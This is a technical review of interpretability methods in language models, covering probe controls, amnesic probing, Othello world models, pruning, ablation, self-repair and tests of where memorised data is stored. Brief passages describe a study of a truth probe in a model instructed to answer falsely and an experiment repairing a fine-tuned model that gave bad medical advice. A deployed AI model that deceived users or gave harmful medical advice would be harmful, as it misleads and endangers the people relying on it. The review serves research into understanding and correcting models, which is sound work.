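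An untrained network is a stricter baseline, because it also mixes information between tokens. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models engineering sketches as text. One probe predicted whether a whole sketch had too few, too many or exactly enough constraints. It scored 0.72 to 0.74 on pretrained models and 0.68 to 0.69 on copies with random weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so pretraining contributed little. Pretraining added more, 0.17 to 0.22, for another probe, which predicted the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. But a more flexible classifier given only the raw coordinates scored about 0.70, as high as the probes, so pretraining had made information already in the input linearly readable.

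This baseline matters for the letter counter of Jain and colleagues. If an untrained attention head spreads its attention evenly over a string, its output is roughly an average of the letters' embeddings, and a linear probe could estimate the share of a's from that average. Reading a count with a probe is therefore weaker evidence that a skill has survived than reading a plot twist. The case for the counter is convincing because of the pruning and retraining results.

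### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a trained classifier, and with enough examples it can learn a task that the model never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this risk by giving the same probe a meaningless task of the same form. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Cat" might always be tag 17 and "ran" always tag 3. Nothing about grammar helps with this, so the probe has to memorise the list. They define

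$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags but made the probe much better at memorising random ones. Restricting the linear probe to ten dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0 and barely changed its accuracy on real tags.

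Selectivity can also change how we interpret a per-block curve. Probes predicted real tags more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that partly relies on memorising each word's tag. A small drop in accuracy between blocks may therefore reflect a loss of information about word identity rather than grammar.

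Shuffling the labels is a simpler control that shows how well the same probe scores when there is nothing to learn. It is easier to pass, because memorising the shuffled training labels does not help the probe on new examples. In Leung's adjective experiment, the probe scored up to 73 points higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, even though the model had computed nothing. Comparisons with shuffled labels, the embedding layer and an untrained model catch different errors, so a probe result needs at least all three.

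*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption, behind control tasks, that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The paper tested a prompt-based probing method, which scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that keeps each word easy to identify will help any probe look up random tags, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation.

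### Confounds in the data

Shuffling the labels cannot expose a confound, because the confound does predict the label. In *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested whether a 1.5-billion-parameter Japanese model represents the social setting that calls for an indirect refusal. The probe reached 95% accuracy, but changing the setting changed the model's preferred reply in only 43% of the 56 items. Braun concludes that the probe had detected the wording of the prompts, which differed along with the setting.

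The remedy depends on knowing what the confound might be. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen test questions in training, compares its probe with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched into a model. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still outperformed those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another.

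### Removing the feature

All these controls concern what the activations contain. To find out whether the model needs a feature, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it and measured the damage. They fit a linear probe, delete the directions it uses, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If a probe uses a single direction $\hat w$ of length 1, the deletion is

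$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Deleting many directions harms a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The model uses the property only if deleting the property's directions does more damage than deleting random ones.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, just before the model predicts words. The table shows the results when the word to predict was visible in the input.

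| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
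| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the phrase boundary result is better evidence that a model may not use what a probe can read. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because removing them meant deleting 738 of its 768 dimensions, which leaves little information of any kind, and random deletion was almost as harmful.

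As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for most properties, which suggests that the deletion had removed little else. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

BERT did use phrase boundaries in some layers. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's own training, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. The last layer may just have carried along information that the middle layers had already used. Probe accuracy also didn't show where parts of speech mattered most. With visible words, probes read parts of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did the most harm at layer 11, where word prediction fell by 41 points.

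Fitting the probe repeatedly is essential. Jiang shows why with a model that stores the same yes-or-no answer $y$ in two coordinates, $h = (y, y)$. A probe that uses the first coordinate fails after its direction is deleted, but a new probe reads $y$ from the second. If the model uses the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though the second still contains $y$. If it uses the second, its accuracy stays the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not need $y$.

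In 58 of 60 runs with small models trained on artificial tasks, a new probe recovered almost all the original accuracy after one direction was deleted. On two of the three tasks, one of which was to track whether a string has an odd number of 1s, deleting one direction reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set of directions reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 4% for random directions. Fine-tuned Pythia-160M lost 71% on the odd-or-even task, compared with 2.4% for random directions, even though some of the information remained. Finding little effect from deleting a single direction is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature.

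### What a weak probe can prove

Defenders of probing reply that a linear probe can do little by itself, because it can only add up weighted activations. Some features, such as Leung's negated adjectives, depend on a combination of inputs. If a linear probe can read such a feature in later layers on new examples, but not at the embedding, the network must have combined the inputs. The evidence is stronger if the probe also generalises to a different kind of case. Luo and colleagues trained their probes without the deleted grammar rules, but the probes could still decode them, and the model could still use those rules to make sense of a context.

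The best-known evidence that a model uses what a probe can read comes from a transformer trained on Othello. Othello is played on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs, so the colour of a square can change many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer to continue lists of moves from random games. It never saw a board or the rules, yet only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not just memorised games.

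Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the model's best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used the board state that the probes decoded, they adjusted its activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked which moves the model predicted as legal. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point, because later layers otherwise pick up information about the old board.

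*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then reported a linear encoding. The model, which plays both sides, represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right on 90.9% of squares at the first measuring point and 99.6% at the best, while those for black and white never exceeded 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same encoding, and that a linear probe succeeded even in a one-layer model.

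With a linear encoding, the edit becomes a single addition at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Without an edit, the model's list of moves contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10. Damage to the model could not explain the drop, because the new moves were correct for the altered board, which only the edit specified.

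In the second half of a game, however, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler rules for nearly full boards. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model apparently used both the board and the simpler rules.

### Causal tests in language models

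Results from language models are more mixed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and studied a probe for truth in its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists, though chance would give about two.

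Removing features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1% for random features. Some of this gap is expected because one list was chosen for its effect on the answer. A better comparison is to choose features using only the probe. Tiwari and colleagues did this by selecting features for their contribution to the probe's score, which depends partly on how active they are, and removing them changed 17.6% of answers. A probe's direction can therefore include features the model uses, along with others that are rarely active or that the model doesn't use.

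*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper division between the features that contribute to a toxicity probe and those that contribute to the next word in Gemma-2-2B. A model may detect an insult quoted in a news report, for example, but continue the report neutrally. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing those that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but left the toxicity score at 101.8. The division was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. The test covers only one word, though, and a model may use what it detected several words later.

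Steering often fails too. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Probes could read the target almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.99) by the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. But adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, and in four of the other five it made the answers worse. The probes' early success suggests that the target may have been closely tied to surface features of the prompt. Xun also edited only one place in the network, and in the Othello model an edit to one layer was unlikely to be enough.

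*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied a probe to the language model Minerva-7B and identified false premises with 77% accuracy. Ablation based on this probe changed three outputs, the same number as an unrelated control. The outcome can also depend on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions that could be used to read a word's broader category in all four models it tested, but in Qwen3 14B these directions only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

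Fine-tuning can narrow the gap between what a probe can read and what the model outputs. In Liang and colleagues' sketch experiments, probes scored at least 0.68 on the relation between two shapes, while the models' answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. LoRA training on 400 labelled pairs substantially improved the answers of the three models they fine-tuned. Better answers alone don't show whether the training connected the output to information that was already readable or taught the models a new way to work out the relation.

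### When a probe finds nothing

The first Othello probes also illustrate the opposite error. Let $s$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is then

$$c = s \cdot p$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. Suppose that the model stores $s$ and $p$ along separate directions. Black discs then have a positive $s$ on black's turns and a negative $s$ on white's, so over a whole game $s$ says nothing about colour. Neither does $p$, and no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A linear probe for colour fails even though the activations determine the colour exactly.

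A probe with a hidden layer can work out a piece's colour by combining whose piece it is with whose turn it is. Nanda suspects that the successful probes of Li and colleagues did this, so that the information they found was real but the probe itself converted it into black and white. A more powerful probe therefore misses less information, but its success is weaker evidence that the model itself has computed what the probe reads. Nanda found the linear encoding by changing the labels rather than using a stronger probe, after he noticed neurons that responded to one arrangement of colours on odd moves and to the reverse on even ones.

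A feature can also be absent at the probed token but present at others. In Braun's Japanese study, probes at the last token of the prompt did no better than chance at reading the unstated subject of a sentence or whether a person belonged to the speaker's own group, but the model's preferred continuation changed with the setting in 77% and 79% of items. Braun suggests that the model computes these features as it generates text. The model can also draw directly on earlier prompt tokens, which the probes did not cover. The probes may also have had too few examples, with 56 items per feature.

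Later blocks can restore a feature after all linear traces of it are gone. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. In one of Jiang's runs, a small non-transformer model still solved the odd-or-even task well after the deletion, although a new probe at that layer scored 51.4%, barely above chance. A probe curve that falls to chance after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the feature.

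## Does a successful removal show where a feature is stored?

Researchers are tempted to conclude more from pruning, which deletes components, than from amnesic probing, which deletes directions from the residual stream. If deleting certain neurons changes a behaviour, they may infer that the feature behind it must be stored in those neurons.

Deleting neurons can remove a behavior even when the feature behind it is stored elsewhere. Suppose a transformer counts the a's in a string in its second block, and one neuron in its fifth block turns the count into an answer. Deleting that neuron ruins the answer but leaves every weight that computes the count in place. Deleting enough unrelated neurons would also ruin the answer, along with much else. A deletion can also fail where the feature is stored. If the third block computes a second copy of the count, deleting the neurons behind the first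 copy may change nothing.

### General damage

Deleting neurons usually makes a network worse at many things at once. Researchers check for this by deleting an equal number of random neurons and by testing the pruned model on unrelated tasks. The random neurons should come from the same blocks as the chosen ones, because deletions do more damage in some blocks than in others. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) searched for the neurons behind individual passages that language models had memorised. They excluded the first block because deleting neurons there impaired recall of all the memorised passages.

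Deleting a random 0.5% of the MLP neurons in each of the other blocks lowered accuracy on a memorised passage by no more than 0.5 percentage points in any of three models. Deleting the 0.5% with the largest outputs lowered it by 25 to 30 points. Even a crude method of choosing neurons can therefore lower accuracy far more than random deletion, probably because most randomly chosen neurons are nearly inactive on any one passage. A stricter control would delete random neurons matched to the chosen ones by activity as well as by block.

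Tests on unrelated tasks can miss damage too. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, pruned the smallest GPT-2 and gave it sentences to complete. For example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had traced this choice to 26 attention heads. Before pruning, the model got it right in 94.8% of 300 sentences.

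After Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest input weights, accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. All 26 heads were still there, but those that copy a name to the output now attended mainly to the wrong name. One of them gave it 60% of its attention and gave the right name 12%. A model that had instead lost 30% of its heads at random still chose the right name in 36.4% of sentences, yet it scored worse on a general test of text prediction.

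Removing 30% of neurons at random also pushed accuracy below chance, to 35.6%, so such a consistent error does not require a carefully chosen set, even though it looks like the loss of something specific, such as a record of which name has already appeared twice. The two deletions also differed by block, because the random one took an equal share from every block while the other took the smallest neurons wherever they were. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that pruning removed the large neurons that give the heads each name's position, but this conflicts with their own method of removing the smallest. The cause of the reversal is therefore still unclear.

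### The value that replaces a neuron

Setting a neuron to zero can remove more than the information it carries. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually 2 and rises to 3 when a feature is present. Setting it to zero when the feature is present takes away 3, of which only 1 concerns the feature. The other 2 are a constant that later blocks have always received.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, therefore separate two effects of ablation: the model loses information, and its activations move outside their usual range. They tested four replacements for randomly chosen attention neurons, which are the individual values a head computes just before its output matrix. The replacements were zero, the neuron's mean, its most common activation (which they call the peak) and an activation resampled from a different input. The table gives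 each model's accuracy after they replaced half of its attention neurons. The first three models predict words and the last classifies images.

| Replacement value | OPT-1.3B | Mistral-7B | RoBERTa-large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common activation | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
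| Resampled | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% | 39.3% |

The choice among the three constant values changed the results by at most 4 points, because most attention neurons have activations centred on zero. Resampling did much more damage. In Mistral, it lowered performance by up to 33 points more than setting neurons to their most common activation, although both methods silenced the same share of neurons. A researcher who used only resampling might greatly overestimate how much the model depended on those neurons.

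The resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text (random pixels for the image model), so they probably gave the model misleading information as well as removing the right information. No constant was best in every case. With 90% of neurons replaced, RoBERTa did slightly better with zeros than with means, and clearly better than with the most common activations. Pochinkov and colleagues left out MLP neurons, where zero may be a poorer substitute because the activation function favours positive values.

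Removing components also affects parts of the network that the researcher never touched. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons at random, the average attention head concentrated on roughly 9 tokens, compared with 11 in the intact model. Removing 70% lowered the number to roughly 8, but the effect disappeared at 50%, so the trend is uncertain. The attention weights had not changed, so the altered residual stream must have caused the drops. Removing 70% of the heads raised the average to about 51 tokens, but much of that increase comes from the removed heads themselves, which attend evenly to all tokens once their weights are set to zero and no longer add anything to the stream.

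### Errors in the scores

Most pruning methods choose neurons by a score, and the score can be wrong before any deletion takes place. The first-order score that Jain and colleagues used treats the loss as a straight line. For two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, a better approximation includes the curvature of the loss, written $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}(0,0) - \mathcal{L}(w_1,w_2) \approx -w_1 g_1 - w_2 g_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{11}w_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{22}w_2^2 + h_{12}w_1 w_2$$

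The first-order score keeps only the first two terms. The next two terms grow with the square of the weight, so doubling a weight quadruples this part of the error if the curvature stays the same. For a large weight, the score can have the wrong sign.

For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$ and training has brought $w$ to 1.5. The loss is 0.125 and the gradient is 0.5, so the score is 0.75. This predicts that deleting the weight will lower the loss by 0.75, six times its current value, but deleting it raises the loss to 0.5. The weight is only slightly too large, so reducing it a little would help. Jain and colleagues measured accuracy after pruning, which reveals such a bad choice but does not find better candidates that the score ranked too low.

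The last term describes how two weights act together, and even a method that deletes every neuron separately and measures the exact result will miss it. Suppose that two neurons each contribute 1 to an output that cannot exceed 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

Deleting either neuron leaves $y$ at 1, so each appears irrelevant. Deleting both brings $y$ to 0.

For each memorised passage, Chang and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, then removed together the 0.5% in each block whose deletion had increased the loss most. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on the passage by 25.9 points. When they instead trained masks for all the neurons at once, much as Haider and colleagues did, removing the same number lowered accuracy by 53.2 points. The exact effects of single deletions were therefore a worse guide to which neurons mattered than a method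 that took combinations into account.

### Self-repair

Other components can also respond when one is deleted. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured a component's importance for the model's preferred next token in two ways. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to that token's score. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace the component's output and let every later part of the network respond.

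They ran 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named player plays, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input they may need, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less after the replacement. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

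McGrath and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a component $x$ that normally equals the right answer $u$, and a backup $f$:

$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the intact network, $x$ produces the whole answer and the backup does nothing. Setting $x$ to zero switches the backup on and leaves $y$ unchanged, so an ablation would make $x$ appear useless.

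The effect is not limited to whole layers or factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 but its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. A search for parts that suppress an ability could mistake such a head for one of them.

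Some of this repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that measures the stream's overall size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the new divisor $S'$ is smaller, which magnifies everything else:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.03. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.515, so the score falls by only about 0.2, even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

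Rescaling is also a reason to avoid replacing a head's output with zeros. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the stream shrank in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99% with the mean and 100% with zeros. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zeros or holding the divisor fixed. Their preference for resampling does not contradict the measurements of Pochinkov and colleagues, because Rushing and Nanda took replacement outputs from ordinary text, not random characters, and changed one head at a time.

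Other repair comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Deleting the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair in the last MLP, but different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. A researcher therefore can't prevent this repair by deleting a fixed set of neurons.

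It is not yet known why models have backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training) as the cause, because their model was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can often do the same job, and that the first to do it also signals to later heads that it is done. As this idea predicts, they found that some heads contributed less when their own output was fed back into their input. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

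### Redundancy and null results

Redundancy can hide a component's role even when no later part of the model responds to its removal. In the example with $\min(1, a+b)$, neuron $b$ behaves the same whether or not $a$ is present. Nief and colleagues found a similar case, in which either of two routes to a film fact could sometimes supply the answer alone.

A null result from deleting one component is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it. Self-repair is easier to detect than redundancy, because researchers can check whether later components changed their outputs. Detecting redundancy requires deleting components in combination, and the 98,304 MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium form almost 5 billion pairs. Trained masks avoid testing each pair, but a penalty on the number of active neurons may cause the mask to remove one of two redundant copies because the other is sufficient.

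Some ablations are still useful despite these problems. Self-repair was usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so ablation can still detect them even if half their effect disappears. The errors are most serious for components of middling importance, and for anyone who uses the size of an ablation's effect to measure how much of a feature a component holds.

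### Tests with a known location

The most direct check is to put information in chosen weights and see whether a method finds them. Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after their models' training data was collected. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested five methods for finding these neurons. Recall is the share of the trained neurons that a method found.

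A second test used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, and nobody knows where in the models these are stored. Chang and colleagues deleted the selected neurons and measured how much accuracy fell on the target passage and on the other memorised passages. A precise method should lower accuracy only on the target passage. The table gives both sets of results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Hard Concrete and Slimming are the two methods that train masks for all neurons together, and Hard Concrete pushes each mask closer to 0 or 1 than Slimming does.

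| Method | Recall, selecting 0.1% of neurons | Recall, selecting 0.5% | Fall on target passage, deleting 0.5% | Fall on other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 48.5% | 86.7% | 53.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Slimming | 48.3% | 73.9% | 45.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0% | 30.2% | 30.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Deleting one by one | 16.5% | 26.6% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |
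| Largest outputs | 21.6% | 52.5% | 25.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

All the methods did far better than chance, so they provide information about storage. But when the best method selected as many neurons as Chang and colleagues had trained, about half of those neurons were wrong. This may slightly understate its precision, because some of the trained neurons may have contributed nothing to the memory. When the researchers spread each sentence over 1% of neurons instead of 0.1%, recall with an equal number of selected neurons fell to 34.3%, so more dispersed information was harder to find.

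Jain and colleagues' first-order score was not among the five methods. The two most similar to it, integrated gradients and deleting neurons one by one, did much worse than the trained masks in larger models. But in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, both found about 54% of the trained neurons, compared with 56% and 59% for the masks. The weakness of scoring neurons separately may therefore matter less in a model as small as the letter counter.

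The methods that erased a passage most thoroughly also did the most harm to other passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, deleting 0.5% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target passage and 14.7 points on the others. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons selected for one mailing address erased other addresses too. The test doesn't show whether the method picked the wrong neurons or the model stores related passages in the same ones.

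Memorised text also seemed to be spread over many layers. In GPT-2 XL, deleting a few neurons in each of 47 layers erased a passage more effectively than deleting the same total number in any one layer. The only exception was the first layer, where deletions harmed all the passages.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) show more directly that information can disappear from a model's answers even when the intervention does not target where it is stored. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and, in most of the network, let the text about each group change only that group's own random 5% of the weights. They then applied methods designed to make a model forget three of the groups.

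To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues computed the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight looked more affected by the forgetting method than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, all the existing methods scored close to chance, which is 0.5. SimNPO, which trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely, scored 0.515. Yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that scored 0.915, which the researchers had restricted to the storage weights.

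The difference became clearer when Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details and asked each question up to 200 times. Some forgotten addresses returned, and the restricted method leaked the fewest. For numeric fields, though, SimNPO did equally well, so poor localisation didn't always make the forgetting less durable.

Methods that adjust weights by training can change an answer in more ways than deleting neurons can. Chang and colleagues argue that erasing a passage by deletion therefore requires finding the right neurons. By this argument, successful pruning is better evidence of where information is stored than successful retraining, but a deleted neuron might only read the information rather than store it.

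### When removing the right neurons still does damage

Side effects do not prove that a method chose the wrong neurons either. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each, so that the models memorised the repeated ones. In a second version, they attached random sequences of tokens to the repeated stories. Deleting neurons found by integrated gradients erased the random sequences with little other damage, but the method did poorly at erasing the natural stories. A pruning method was only partly successful with both and did more general damage when removing the natural stories.

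One reason may be that a model memorises natural text partly with the neurons it uses for language in general. Ghosal and colleagues prove that training a simplified linear network does not lead to a solution that separates memorisation from general language use. Random tokens have less in common with ordinary text, so their memorisation is easier to separate. Known-location tests based on unusual strings may therefore make localisation look easier than it is for ordinary features.

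Ghosal and colleagues also tried to force a separation by letting the repeated stories update only one group of MLP neurons and all other stories update only the rest. They therefore knew exactly which neurons each set of stories had updated, but deleting the first group still made the model worse at stories it had never seen, and the damage grew as training continued. The first group had been active while the second was learning, so the second had come to depend on it, which they call co-adaptation.

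The same could happen in fine-tuning. If a wrapper forms early, the rest of the network keeps training with it in place, so deleting the wrapper later would not return the model to its pretrained state, even if a researcher found every neuron in it. Low learning rates and short training should limit how much the rest of the network changes, which may be one reason the letter counter recovered so well.

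Their eventual solution, memorization sinks, changes training so that removal works better. All the text updates the same 70% of the MLP neurons. The other 30% form a pool, and each story switches on its own fixed subset of that pool. Details specific to one story tend to build up in its subset, where other stories interfere with them less. The rest of the network also can't rely on any one subset, since each is usually switched off. After training, the researchers delete the whole pool.

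In the small model, deleting the pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. The loss on new stories stayed close to that of a normally trained model. The result partly held in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, where deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between memorised and new stories. Some of the memory remained in the shared neurons, even with a storage site built in from the start. Sinks outperformed both pruning and integrated gradients in the small model, but they require a change to training, so they can't locate features in a model that is already trained.

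### Repair sites and storage sites

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 suggests that researchers can repair a fine-tuned model without editing the weights that fine-tuning changed. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gave bad medical advice. According to the experiment's description, fine-tuning had trained only a small LoRA adapter on the MLPs' output matrices, so the researchers knew beforehand where the change was stored. Removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly.

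The experimenter instead ran both models on the same question and copied parts of the original model's activations into the fine-tuned one. The candidates for copying were 784 attention heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons. A search that added one candidate at a time selected 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP groups. With these heads' outputs copied over, the fine-tuned model gave safe answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions, compared with 3 without the copying and 30 for the original model. Another language model graded the answers without being shown which version had written them.

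If fine-tuning changed only MLP weights, the 17 heads had the same weights in both models. Their outputs differed because earlier MLPs had changed their input from the residual stream. Copying in the heads' outputs from the original model kept part of that change from affecting the answer. Intervening on the heads could therefore restore the old behaviour even though the weights responsible for the new behaviour were in the MLPs.

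The design also made it hard for the search to select the storage site. Copying a group of MLP neurons replaces the activations that enter the output matrix but leaves the altered matrix in place, so the absence of MLP groups from the final set isn't evidence that the MLPs were unimportant. A fairer comparison would also have copied the MLPs' outputs, which come after the altered matrix.

The search's ranking step also casts doubt on the claim that the adapter changed only MLP matrices. The search ranked all 1,008 candidates by how much the adapter had changed their weights and kept the top 200. If the adapter had changed only MLP matrices, every head would have scored zero and the MLP groups should have filled the list. Since heads made the list, either the ranking measured something else or the adapter had changed attention weights too. In the second case, some of the 17 heads could have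 been storage sites.

The repair was not entirely specific to medicine either. On multiple-choice questions, copying the chosen heads raised the preference for safe medical answers by 8.0 units, compared with 1.5 for 17 random heads. It also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 units, compared with 0.2 for the random set. The experimenter did not copy the same heads' outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original, which would have tested whether those heads were sufficient to produce the bad advice.

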